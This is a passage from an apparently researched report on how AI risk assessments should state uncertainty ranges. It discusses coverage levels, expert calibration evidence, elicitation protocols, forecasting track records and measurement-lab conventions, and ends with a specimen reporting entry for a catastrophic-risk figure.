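Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks with extreme tails and recommend modelling these separately. But the abstract of their methodology paper gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of the method's output. In the simulation, all the randomness comes from uncertainty about the parameters, and none from chance variation in a particular year. Supporting a statement about one year's damage would require a second layer of random draws, which they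 list only as a possible extension.

An example in the same paper's introduction, being 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model achieves a certain test score, fits the simulation better. This puts the 10th percentile at $1 billion and leaves the size of the damage very uncertain. With a lognormal distribution and an error factor of 3, the mean would be about $2.9 billion and the 95th percentile about $7 billion. With an error factor of 10, the mean would be about $16 billion and the 95th percentile about $60 billion.

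As in reactor studies, the ranges leave out most of the uncertainty about the risk model itself. The simulation assumes that the tests measure an AI system's abilities correctly. Murray and colleagues think that the chance of a test missing some of these abilities would be the largest source of uncertainty if they included it. They also omit the term that would normally represent unmodelled routes to a successful attack. In the companion paper, they assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, and they don't model how defenders might respond. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

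### The coherence scores

Murray and colleagues also checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when they had more reason for doubt. They had no true values to check against, so they treated disagreement with the group as a reason for doubt. For each estimate, they recorded the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. The coherence score is the Spearman rank correlation between these two numbers.

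Suppose an expert's best guesses for three probabilities are 5, 20 and 40 percentage points from the group's average. If the corresponding ranges are 10, 30 and 50 points wide, the score is 1, because the ranges get wider as the disagreement grows. If the widths are in the opposite order, the score is −1. A score near zero means the expert's ranges tended to be neither wider nor narrower where the expert disagreed more with the group.

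The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Murray and colleagues conclude that some experts adjust their ranges sensibly, while others may be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

The first half of that conclusion is easier to accept than the second. Because the score depends only on rankings, the expert in the example would also get a score of 1 with ranges of 1, 3 and 5 points, even though none of these would reach the group's average. A low score is also hard to interpret, because an expert with good private information might reasonably disagree with the group and still give a narrow range. Murray and colleagues point out that all the experts could be far from the truth.

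Mixed coverage levels add to the problem because each width is the highest value minus the lowest, with no adjustment for stated confidence. An expert who is equally unsure about two quantities but gives a 60% range for the first and a 95% range for the second will have a wider second range, which changes the ranking. Converting every range to the same coverage level first would have been easy and made the scores more informative.

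Two odd answers suggest that some of the experts found the task hard. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI ability.

### What the EU Code accepts

A developer can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) without reporting a range. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code accepts a risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution or any other adequate format, and the estimate may be in words, numbers or both. Its examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix entry that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The most numerical example is a matrix entry of the form "X-Y% x X-Y EUR damage".

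That last format has the problem this reference began with. If a developer enters "1–5% × €1–10 billion", the two ranges might be fixed categories in a matrix, like the coarse bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, which have no coverage level. They might also be credible intervals for the probability and the damage. If each has 90% coverage and the two are independent, the chance that both contain their true values is 81%. Only the probability distribution would let readers work out an interval at whatever width they need.

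The Code does require developers to allow for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers must include a safety margin when they compare a risk with a threshold. The margin should cover possible changes in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment itself, and safeguards that might fail.

A margin gives less protection when the estimate is more uncertain. Suppose a developer's median estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year and the threshold is 1 in 1,000, a tenfold margin. With a lognormal distribution, the chance that the true frequency exceeds the threshold is well below 0.1% for an error factor of 3, 5% for an error factor of 10, and 13% for an error factor of 30. A regulator who saw only the estimate and the margin could not tell these cases apart.

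Ziosi and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to present risk estimates so that readers can use them and still see the uncertainty, and they list this as an open problem. They also have some sympathy for caution about using numbers. Numerical scores can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as an estimate, and there are no past cases of loss of control over AI to count.

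Murray and colleagues at SaferAI take the opposite view, arguing that a forecast of a "significant" increase in harm is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast of a tenfold increase, so people learn less from it. Experts can also see where they disagree when they give numbers. Both arguments favour printing the coverage level, because without it a range is harder to prove wrong and looks more precise than it is.

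### What developers compare with their limits

Most developers' safety policies do not depend on a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues reviewed the 2025 frameworks of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards, and the companies test their models against these thresholds. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the best current practice for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

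A range around a test score can help with such a threshold because it shows how likely the model is to have crossed it. But the range doesn't measure how much harm would follow, or how much the safeguards would reduce it. This is Murray and colleagues' main objection to the current approach. A company that doesn't estimate the risk can't show that its safeguards are sufficient.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that insurers could supply the missing estimates. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would receive summary statistics, which could include a credible interval. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism when they estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack for a government programme.

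Carpenter and colleagues are especially concerned about catastrophes that nobody has thought of yet. They recommend repeating the process to turn more of these into scenarios that underwriters can assess. Any interval produced in the meantime would cover only the scenarios the underwriters had assessed, so a 90% label would overstate its coverage of the total risk.

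## Which widths experts can judge and outcomes can test

A stated coverage level is useful only if assessors can produce ranges that contain the true value that often. Psychologists have tested this for decades by asking people for intervals around quantities with known values. People are well calibrated if their 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. The share of intervals that contain it is called the hit rate, and for 90% intervals it is usually far below 90%.

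### Hit rates at 90%

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that 90% intervals typically contain the true value about 50% of the time. To test whether experts do better, they asked students at a Californian university and information technology professionals for intervals about both the university and the IT industry. Each group was expert on only one subject. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

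If errors are normally distributed, a 50% hit rate for 90% intervals means that the intervals are too narrow by a factor of 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4. For a risk estimated on a log scale, an assessor this overconfident who reports an error factor of 10 should report about 275, which is wide enough to put the mean above the 95th percentile. Nobody has shown that AI risk assessors are this overconfident, but there is no obvious reason to assume that they are much better calibrated.

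Overconfidence also appears in ordinary professional work. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, searched more than 100 software projects and found three where developers had estimated a minimum and maximum number of hours for each activity and then recorded the actual hours in a comparable form. The developers meant their ranges to be very unlikely to miss the actual hours, but the hit rates were 21%, 33% and 44%. In 13 student projects with explicit 90% intervals, the average hit rate was 62%.

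The students may have done better because nobody expected precise estimates from them, and because their course covered overconfidence. One professional developer said that a very wide range "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence". An AI company that reports a wide range for a catastrophic risk probably faces similar pressure.

The scarcity of usable records matters because people who never compare their ranges with outcomes have little chance to improve. Feedback helps, but slowly. In another experiment, 12 software professionals gave 90% intervals for 30 tasks and learned the true effort after each one. Their intervals contained the true effort for 64% of the first ten tasks and 81% of the last ten.

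### Narrower coverage levels

If experts are bad at 90% intervals, one remedy is to ask for 66% or 50% intervals instead. This reduces measured overconfidence, but partly because people give much the same range whatever percentage they are asked for.

Jørgensen and colleagues showed this with 105 computer science students, who estimated how long a programming task would take them. The students were in four groups, each giving ranges at a different coverage level. The table gives the median width of each group's ranges as a multiple of the best estimate. The last column shows how wide the ranges should have been if the 50% group's ranges were the right width and the uncertainty was normally distributed.

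| Coverage level requested | Students | Median width | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Each student saw only one percentage, so the experiment shows that the requested percentage may have no influence on an assessor who considers only one. It doesn't show that people can't tell 50% from 99%. Jørgensen and colleagues expected that most people would give a wider range at 99% if asked for both.

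Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found the same stability in five experiments, with both numerical and verbal confidence levels. When asked how likely their "90%" intervals were to contain the answer, people sometimes said 50% or less, and the hit rates were lower still. People were less overconfident when they gave 50% intervals or chose a range without an assigned level. Much of the error therefore came from labeling a range 90% when the person who gave it was less confident than that.

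When nominal 90% intervals have a 50% hit rate, assessors may be drawing the same range whatever level is requested. Asking for 50% intervals would then make them perfectly calibrated without changing what they know or write down. Alternatively, their whole distribution may be too narrow by a factor of 2.4. Their 66% intervals would then have a hit rate of 30% and their 50% intervals 22%, so asking for narrower intervals would hardly help.

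The evidence falls between these extremes, though closer to the first. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, asked each participant for 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for future share prices. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, a later paper on question formats, the 90% intervals were too narrow, the 70% intervals were about right and the 50% intervals were too wide. The participants did not widen their ranges enough between 50% and 90%. Most of the errors were slight, however. The participants also had identical information about each share, which made their task much easier than judging the risk of a catastrophe with no precedent.

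A 66% range from such an assessor would be better calibrated than a 90% range, but it would not show a regulator how bad the upper tail could be.

### Changing the question

The wording of the question can matter as much as the coverage level. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared asking for an 80% interval in a single question with asking separately for a value that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and a value that it had a 90% chance of falling below. The two methods should give the same central 80% interval, but separate questions moderately reduced overconfidence. For a comparison of this kind, Mandelkern and a co-author cite hit rates of 39% for the single question and 57% for the pair, which is still 23 percentage points below the intended 80%.

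Separate questions about the upper and lower bounds probably make people think of reasons the value might be high and then of different reasons it might be low. They also specify how much probability lies in each tail, which a request for "an 80% range" does not. Teigen and Jørgensen similarly got wider intervals by asking "more than" and "less than" questions separately or by asking for improbable upper and lower values.

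Another approach is to fix the range and ask for the probability. In two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), people who had to produce intervals were overconfident, but overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given interval contained the answer. This approach suits risk assessment, where regulators often know which frequency worries them. An expert might find "How likely is it that the frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year?" easier to answer well than a request for the 95th percentile.

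In a doctoral dissertation, Haran extended this idea to the whole range of possible values. Participants divided 100% among a set of intervals that together covered every possibility, and Haran derived an interval estimate from their answers. These estimates had significantly higher hit rates than either direct 90% intervals or separate questions about the 5th and 95th percentiles. The AI risk survey by Saeri and colleagues used a similar format. Its weakness is that the choice of intervals suggests to participants which values are plausible. A form whose highest category starts at 1 in 1,000 a year would probably produce lower estimates than one that goes up to 1 in 10.

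Researchers can also combine several people's ranges. Park and Budescu reanalysed two earlier datasets and found that combined intervals were less overconfident than individual ones. They tried averaging the ends, taking the median of the ends, "enveloping" (taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end) and averaging probabilities. Averaging the ends leaves the average width unchanged, so it can only help by putting the centre in a better place. Enveloping gives a range at least as wide as the widest individual one, and that range tends to widen as the panel grows, so its coverage depends on the number of people.

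None of this corrects an error that everyone shares. In another study, Jørgensen and colleagues asked 20 professionals for 90% intervals for the number of hours a project had taken. The actual figure was about 2,400. Only two intervals contained it, and all 20 best estimates were too low. When the professionals discussed the project in five teams, two of the team intervals contained the actual figure.

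### What three elicitation protocols ask for

Researchers who collect expert judgements for risk studies usually follow a written protocol. Three common ones make different choices about width:

| Protocol | What experts judge | How the answers are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical model | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Weighted average, based on each expert's record on test questions |
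| Sheffield framework | Quartiles, or points that divide the range into equally likely thirds | Group agreement on one distribution |
| IDEA | Lowest value, highest value, best guess and confidence in the range | Usually an average, after discussion and a second round |

Cooke chose the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which an analyst can score. Experts give these percentiles for the questions of interest and for a set of "seed" questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The percentiles divide the possible values into four groups, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The expert's calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the percentiles were right. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow, and therefore informative, the expert's distributions are.

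Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. The true value falls below the expert's 5th percentile once, between the 5th percentile and the median four times, between the median and the 95th percentile five times, and never above the 95th. The usual approximation gives a calibration score of about 0.68. If a second expert's counts for the same four ranges are three, two, three and two, the score is about 0.014, and a study with a cut-off of 0.05 would give that expert no weight.

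The Sheffield framework has experts divide the possible values into equally likely ranges instead of asking them for the tails directly, because people find it easier to judge which of two ranges is more likely than to judge a 1-in-20 chance. An expert either picks a median and then splits each half into two equally likely parts, or picks two points that make three equally likely parts. A facilitator helps the group agree on a distribution that an impartial observer would find reasonable after hearing the discussion, fits a curve and shows the experts what the curve implies about the tails.

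The tails depend heavily on which curve is fitted. In the running example, the quartiles are 0.000039 and 0.00026 a year. A lognormal curve through them has a 95th percentile of 0.001, but it would be 0.0018 with the heavy-tailed distribution from the section on mixed widths and 0.00055 with the flat one. The experts can object to an implausible tail when they see it, but that requires the difficult judgement the method was meant to avoid.

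SaferAI used the question format from IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") for the cybersecurity experts. Experts give the two ends of their range before their best guess, so that the best guess doesn't anchor the ends, and each expert chooses the confidence level. Analysts then have to convert the ranges to a common confidence level, often by the linear rescaling that fails for skewed frequencies.

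The case for this format comes partly from three studies in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). In two of them, 21 and 24 specialists in public health and epidemiology estimated rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. On average, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time. This shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3) was much smaller than in earlier research.

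Two of the studies compared the four-step question with a three-step version that assigned a confidence level. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 1.18). This supports using the four-step format, but the true benefit could be almost nothing or very large.

### Counting hits

To test stated coverage, an assessor needs a list of intervals written down in advance, the true values, and enough of them. The usual test asks whether there are more misses than luck would explain. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of wrongly calling a calibrated assessor overconfident and wants an 80% chance of catching a real shortfall. If *p*₀ is the stated coverage and *p*₁ the true coverage, the number of intervals needed is approximately

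*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

About 33 intervals are enough to detect that 90% intervals contain the true value only 75% of the time. Detecting the same 15-point shortfall in 66% intervals, from 66% to 51%, takes about 64 because the number of hits varies more by chance when the expected hit rate is closer to half.

With 33 intervals, a calibrated assessor would expect about three misses, and seven or more would count as evidence of overconfidence. (An exact calculation gives this rule about a 75% chance of catching the shortfall, slightly below the 80% from the formula.)

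Equal shortfalls in percentage points are not equal degrees of overconfidence, however. A normal 90% interval that holds 75% is too narrow by a factor of 1.43. The fairer comparison is to apply that factor at every level:

| Stated coverage | True coverage if 1.43 times too narrow | Intervals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | about 80 |
| 66% | 50% | about 53 |
| 80% | 63% | about 39 |
| 90% | 75% | about 33 |
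| 95% | 83% | about 31 |

People judge 90% intervals badly, but testers need fewer outcomes to discover this than they would with narrower intervals. The psychology experiments can obscure this argument for wide intervals. Widening the interval from 90% to 95% barely reduces the number of outcomes needed any further.

The test has two limits. It counts misses on both sides together, whereas a regulator cares mostly about values above the upper end. A tester needs about 72 outcomes to detect that 12.5% of true values, rather than 5%, lie above a stated 95th percentile. The test also assumes that misses are independent. If every pair of misses has a correlation of 0.2, because the same surprise affects many questions, 33 outcomes provide only as much information as about 4.5 independent ones. The 20 professionals who estimated one software project are an extreme case, since they gave 20 intervals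 for a single outcome.

### The interval score

A hit rate can also reward useless ranges. An assessor who makes nine intervals absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow would be right about nine times in ten. Statisticians therefore use the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a central interval from *L* to *U* with coverage 1 − *α*, and a true value *x*, the score is

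(*U* − *L*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which *x* falls outside the interval),

and a lower score is better. The multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and about 5.9 for a 66% interval. These values make honesty the best policy, because an assessor minimises the expected score by giving the percentiles they actually believe.

For accident frequencies, it makes sense to measure width and distance in factors of ten. The running example's 90% interval, from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year, has a width of 2. If the true frequency were 0.0002, the assessor who gave that interval would score 2, and a colleague who gave 0.000001 to 0.01 would score 4. If the true frequency were 0.003, the first assessor would miss by 0.48 and score about 11.5, while the colleague would still score 4.

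If uncertainty is normal, 90% intervals half as wide as they should be worsen the average score over many quantities by 52%, and intervals twice as wide as they should be worsen it by 60%. Scores for different coverage levels are not comparable because the penalty changes with the level, so a forecaster who switches between 66% and 90% intervals can't treat a lower score as an improvement.

### The cost of going further out

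Wide intervals also require more evidence because few observations fall in the tails. On average, about one in 6 observations falls above the 83rd percentile, one in 20 above the 95th and one in 40 above the 97.5th. If an analyst estimates percentiles by ranking *n* independent observations from a normal distribution, the standard error is about 1.5 standard deviations divided by √*n* for the 83rd percentile, 2.1 for the 95th and 2.7 for the 97.5th.

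With 100 observations from the running example's distribution, one standard error would be a factor of 1.23 at the 83rd percentile, 1.34 at the 95th and 1.45 at the 97.5th. An analyst who trusts the lognormal shape can reduce these factors to about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7 by fitting a curve to all the data. The reduction depends on an assumption about the tail, where there are few cases to check it.

An expert's memory of past cases presumably has a similar limit. Someone who has seen a dozen comparable incidents has some basis for estimating an 83rd percentile but very little for estimating a 97.5th.

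### The record of AI forecasts

Catastrophes supply no list of outcomes with which to score anyone. The closest substitute is forecasts of AI progress, many of which have now come due. The most useful set comes from a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes:

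| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer-use tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
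| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If the medians were unbiased and the questions independent, five or more outcomes would be above the median 23% of the time, so the count is no evidence that forecasters systematically guess too low. The sizes of the errors are more informative. Forecasters were close on several tests of ability but were off by a factor of about two on revenue and about three on public concern.

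This comparison tests central figures and doesn't measure how often the outcomes fell inside people's ranges, but it does show how wide the ranges had to be to include the true revenue. A forecaster with a lognormal distribution and a median of $16 billion needed an error factor of at least 1.9 for a 90% interval to include it, and at least 3 for a 66% interval to do so. Many respondents missed for the same reason. They had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

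Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. On the usual squared-error measure, someone who had answered 50% each time would have done slightly better, though three outcomes are far too few to judge by. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

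Other forecasters have missed in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%, up from a starting point of 72%. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon for the whole of 2026 that already looked too conservative by early March. An earlier Planned Obsolescence post rated its author's 2025 forecasts as somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

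A longer test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI benchmark results that later occurred, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 38 questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so there are too few AI questions for a coverage test.

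A direct test of 90% intervals is under way. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, including requests for 90% intervals on quantities such as the number of theorems an AI system would prove. In February 2025 it was too early to score the answers, though Carlini already suspected that his readers were overconfident. The questions may provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would, since one unexpectedly fast or slow year would affect many of the answers.

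A good forecasting record would be most relevant to the inputs of a catastrophic-risk model. One input is the ability of next year's AI systems, and forecasters can learn within months whether their ranges contained the result. The number of attackers, or the share who use AI, is more like revenue, which also depends on how people behave and was one of the things forecasters predicted worst. A good record would be even less relevant to the frequency of a catastrophe, which also depends on how the inputs combine and on events that nobody has modelled.

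The assessors' forecasting record is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If their 90% intervals for next year's benchmark scores contained only half the outcomes, a regulator would have good reason to distrust their narrower claims about catastrophe. If the intervals contained nine in ten, that would show skill at extrapolating recent trends, but a first catastrophe has no such trend to extrapolate.

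## What a reporting convention should fix

Regulators who want comparable risk figures have to choose a width, even though experts judge wide intervals badly. They have five realistic options: a 66% interval, the 5th to 95th percentiles, a 95% interval, a fixed set of five percentiles, or any width the developer chooses and labels. None is best in every respect, and with any of them readers still need to know what the range describes and how it was produced.

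### Five candidates

The "outcomes needed" column gives the number of past outcomes a tester would need to detect ranges that are 1.43 times too narrow, the same overconfidence as in the previous section. The tester counts only the values above the upper end of the range.

| Candidate | Probability above the upper end | Can experts judge it? | Outcomes needed | Existing use | Room for manipulation |
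|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% interval | 17% | Fairly well | 143 | IPCC "likely" ranges | Large: the tail is invisible |
| 5th to 95th percentiles | 5% | Often too narrow | 72 | Reactor studies, IPCC default | Moderate |
| 95% interval | 2.5% | Probably no better | 67 | Test results, trials, surveys | Moderate |
| Five percentiles (5, 17, 50, 83, 95) | 5% | Inner ones better than outer ones | 72 at the 95th | Combines both IPCC widths | Smallest: the shape is visible |
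| Free choice with a label | Varies | Assessors pick a level they trust | Varies | SaferAI's human experts | Largest: the width itself |

The case for a 66% interval is that assessors can believe in it. The investors in Budescu and Du's study were well calibrated at 70%, and the IPCC gave no range wider than "likely" (at least 66% probability) for future sea level. But readers who need the tail will estimate a 95th percentile themselves, using a tail shape that the assessors never endorsed.

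If reports give the 5th and 95th percentiles, readers don't have to extrapolate from a narrower interval. Readers who want a 66% interval can derive it fairly safely from the 90% one, so the wider interval can serve both groups. Reactor analysts have used these percentiles for decades, and the IPCC's default interval has had the same width since 2021. The main objection is correct that assessors will often make the interval too narrow, but a tester could detect this with half as many outcomes as at the 83rd percentile.

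Many scientists would expect a 95% interval. METR, Saeri and colleagues and the biology trial all report one, so a developer could use the same width for test results and risk estimates. But because the width is familiar, a reader could mistake an interval that covers only sampling error for one that covers all the uncertainty about a risk. A 95% interval also extends further into the tails of the distribution, which assessors know least about, and is hardly any easier to test than a 90% interval.

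The set of five percentiles contains both IPCC widths and gives some information about the shape of the tail. A reader can divide ln(95th/50th) by ln(83rd/50th). The result is 1.72 for a lognormal distribution, about 1.4 for the flat distribution from the section on mixed widths, and about 2.1 for the heavy-tailed one. This ratio is informative only if the assessors judged all five percentiles themselves. If they judge three and a computer fills in the 17th and 83rd from a lognormal curve, the ratio will be 1.72 whatever they believe about the tail. Judging five percentiles is also more work, and SaferAI's experts already had to make about 50 estimates in each round, so it makes sense to require the full set only for the final risk figure.

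Letting assessors choose the interval width allows them to report one that their evidence supports. Friedlingstein and colleagues chose 68% for roughly this reason, and a format in which experts choose their own confidence level reduced overconfidence in studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues. But a developer can also choose the width after seeing the limit it has to meet. Developer C, in the section on mixed widths, passed by reporting a 50% interval. Labelling the interval with its width would not have changed that result unless the regulator had also converted the interval to a standard width.

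The five percentiles seem the best choice for a headline figure, with the 5th, 50th and 95th as the minimum. They are modestly better than a plain 90% interval. Either option is much better than letting developers choose the width, because they could pick the one that suits them and readers would have to convert between widths to compare figures.

### How measurement laboratories do it

Laboratories that calibrate weights and instruments have dealt with the same problem. In 1993 John Lyons, director of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote that nearly all of the institute's results came with a statement of uncertainty, but that its staff had never had a uniform way to express it. A committee he had appointed the year before proposed a single policy, and *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt,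 1994) explains it to the staff.

Under the policy, staff estimate the standard deviation of a result, which they call its standard uncertainty. They multiply this by a coverage factor, *k*, to get the expanded uncertainty, *U*, which is the number after the ± sign. They must report either *U* and *k* or the standard uncertainty. By convention *k* is 2. Staff may use another value only for a specific application with an established and documented requirement, and they must describe how they chose it. They must also list every component of the uncertainty and explain how they evaluated each one, either in the report or in a cited published document.

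The policy fixes the multiplier but not the coverage level. A *k* of 2 gives about 95% coverage if the errors are normal and the standard uncertainty is well known. Staff don't have to state a coverage level, but if they do, they must give the basis for it. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty* adds that some readers will assume 95% anyway, so staff should point out when the level is significantly different.

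The same document shows three ways to report one 100-gram weight with a standard uncertainty of 0.35 milligrams, which a reader can tell apart only because each has a label. The first is ±0.70 milligrams, with *k* = 2 and about 95% coverage. The second is ±0.79 milligrams, with *k* = 2.26 and also about 95% coverage, for a case where the standard uncertainty comes from limited data. The third is the standard uncertainty itself, 0.35 milligrams, with about 68% coverage.

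The international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) is a later edition of the document on which NIST based its policy. It is looser than that policy about the coverage factor, *k*, which it says will generally be between 2 and 3, but stricter about coverage. Under the *Guide*, laboratories that report an expanded uncertainty should fully define what they measured and give the units, *k*, the approximate coverage level and how they determined that level. The *Guide* also suggests that they ask whether someone could update the result if new data appeared.

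An AI convention could not copy NIST's multiplier of two standard deviations. In the running example the mean is 0.00027 a year and the standard deviation is 0.00066, so the mean plus or minus two standard deviations runs from −0.001 to 0.0016. Percentiles avoid impossible negative values. But the convention could copy the idea of one default width, with exceptions that the author has to justify, and it could copy NIST's enforcement. NIST makes its unit directors responsible for compliance and requires its editorial review boards to ensure that publications conform.

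JCGM warns laboratories not to confuse an evaluation of uncertainty with a safety limit, and not to widen a range to cover a known error that they could correct. Both warnings apply directly to AI. If a developer knows that its tests understate what a model can do, it should raise its central estimate as well as reconsider the range. The safety margin that the EU Code requires should be reported on its own line, so that readers can see how large it is.

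### The other fields

The convention should first require a definition of the quantity being reported, because readers can't interpret a rate without knowing what it counts. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's limit of one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. They convert this to one per 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes continuous flight. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly this rate would expect one such failure every 20 years. An AI figure could refer to one model, one developer or the whole industry, so the entry needs to specify the unit, the period and what counts as a catastrophe.

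The conditions a figure assumes can matter more than the width of its interval. Suppose the figure in the running example assumes that the developer's safeguards work. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance they will fail for the whole year, which would make accidents 100 times as frequent. The mean is 0.00027 a year if the safeguards work, but 0.0016 when the chance of failure is included. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise IPCC authors to consider judging causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. A developer could do the same by reporting the figure that assumes working safeguards alongside the probability that they work.

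The entry should name the percentiles at the ends of the range, because "90% interval" does not specify them. It should also give both the median and the mean. The running example's five percentiles imply a mean of at least 0.00014 a year, but they set no useful upper limit on it without a restriction on the top 5% of the distribution.

Readers also need to know which of parameter, model and completeness uncertainty the range includes. If the report doesn't say, they may compare a range that allows for model error with one that doesn't. They may also count the same uncertainty twice, which JCGM warns laboratories against. If assessors widen an error factor from 10 to 16.6 to allow for model error, and a reviewer then repeats the allowance, the error factor becomes 25 and the 95th percentile rises from 0.0017 to 0.0025.

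A range from one assessor can look like a range from a divided panel. Suppose one expert has a median of 1 in 100,000 a year and another has a median of 1 in 1,000, each with an error factor of 3. If an analyst gives them equal weight, the pooled median is 1 in 10,000 and the 90% interval runs from about 0.000004 to 0.0024. But the true frequency has only about a 4% chance of being within a factor of three of that median, because each expert thinks it is almost certainly outside that range. An entry for a panel should therefore show how the analyst combined the answers and list each expert's percentiles.

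The method field records which numbers people estimated, which ones a computer calculated, and what curve it fitted. This stops readers from treating a calculated 95th percentile as an expert's considered opinion about the tail.

The last field is the statistic that the developer compares with a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) examines how other industries use such thresholds and how AI companies might. It distinguishes direct use, in which the threshold feeds straight into a decision, from indirect use, such as helping a company decide where to set a capability threshold. It also treats the type and level of risk as separate parts of a threshold's definition.

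Third, the convention should fix which statistic is compared with the risk threshold. If the threshold is 0.0005 a year, the running example passes on its median, mean and 83rd percentile but fails on its 95th. If the threshold is 0.0002, it passes only on its median. American reactor regulators chose the mean. A developer that sets its own rule can always choose the median, the most lenient of these. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. It would make sense for the body that sets the threshold to choose the statistic too.

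### A specimen entry

This is how the running example might look with every field filled in. The accident, the conditions and the threshold are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Accidents that kill at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without the developer's AI models |
| Unit and period | Events per year, all of the developer's models together, during 2027 |
| Conditions | Safeguards work as they did in testing; 5% chance that they fail for the whole year, which would multiply the frequency by 100 |
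| 5th, 17th, 50th, 83rd and 95th percentiles | 0.00001, 0.000026, 0.0001, 0.00038, 0.001 |
| Mean | 0.00027 |
| Parameter uncertainty | Included |
| Model uncertainty | Excluded; an error factor of 5 would raise the mean to 0.00043 and the 95th percentile to 0.0017 |
| Completeness uncertainty | Excluded; covers only the accident scenarios in the annex |
| Whose judgement | One distribution agreed by five assessors; individual answers in the annex |
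| Method | Assessors judged the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles; the other figures come from a lognormal curve |
| Threshold | 0.0005 a year, compared with the mean; 1-in-8 chance that the true frequency is higher |
| Safety margin | None in the percentiles; the mean is 46% below the threshold |
| Change since last report | First report |

The developer passes, but a reader can see how much the result depends on the conditions. If the 5% chance of failed safeguards were included, the mean would be 0.0016 and the developer would fail by a factor of three. The entry doesn't settle which of the two figures the regulator should use, but it makes the question hard for either side to overlook.

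### Meeting a width-only rule and still misleading

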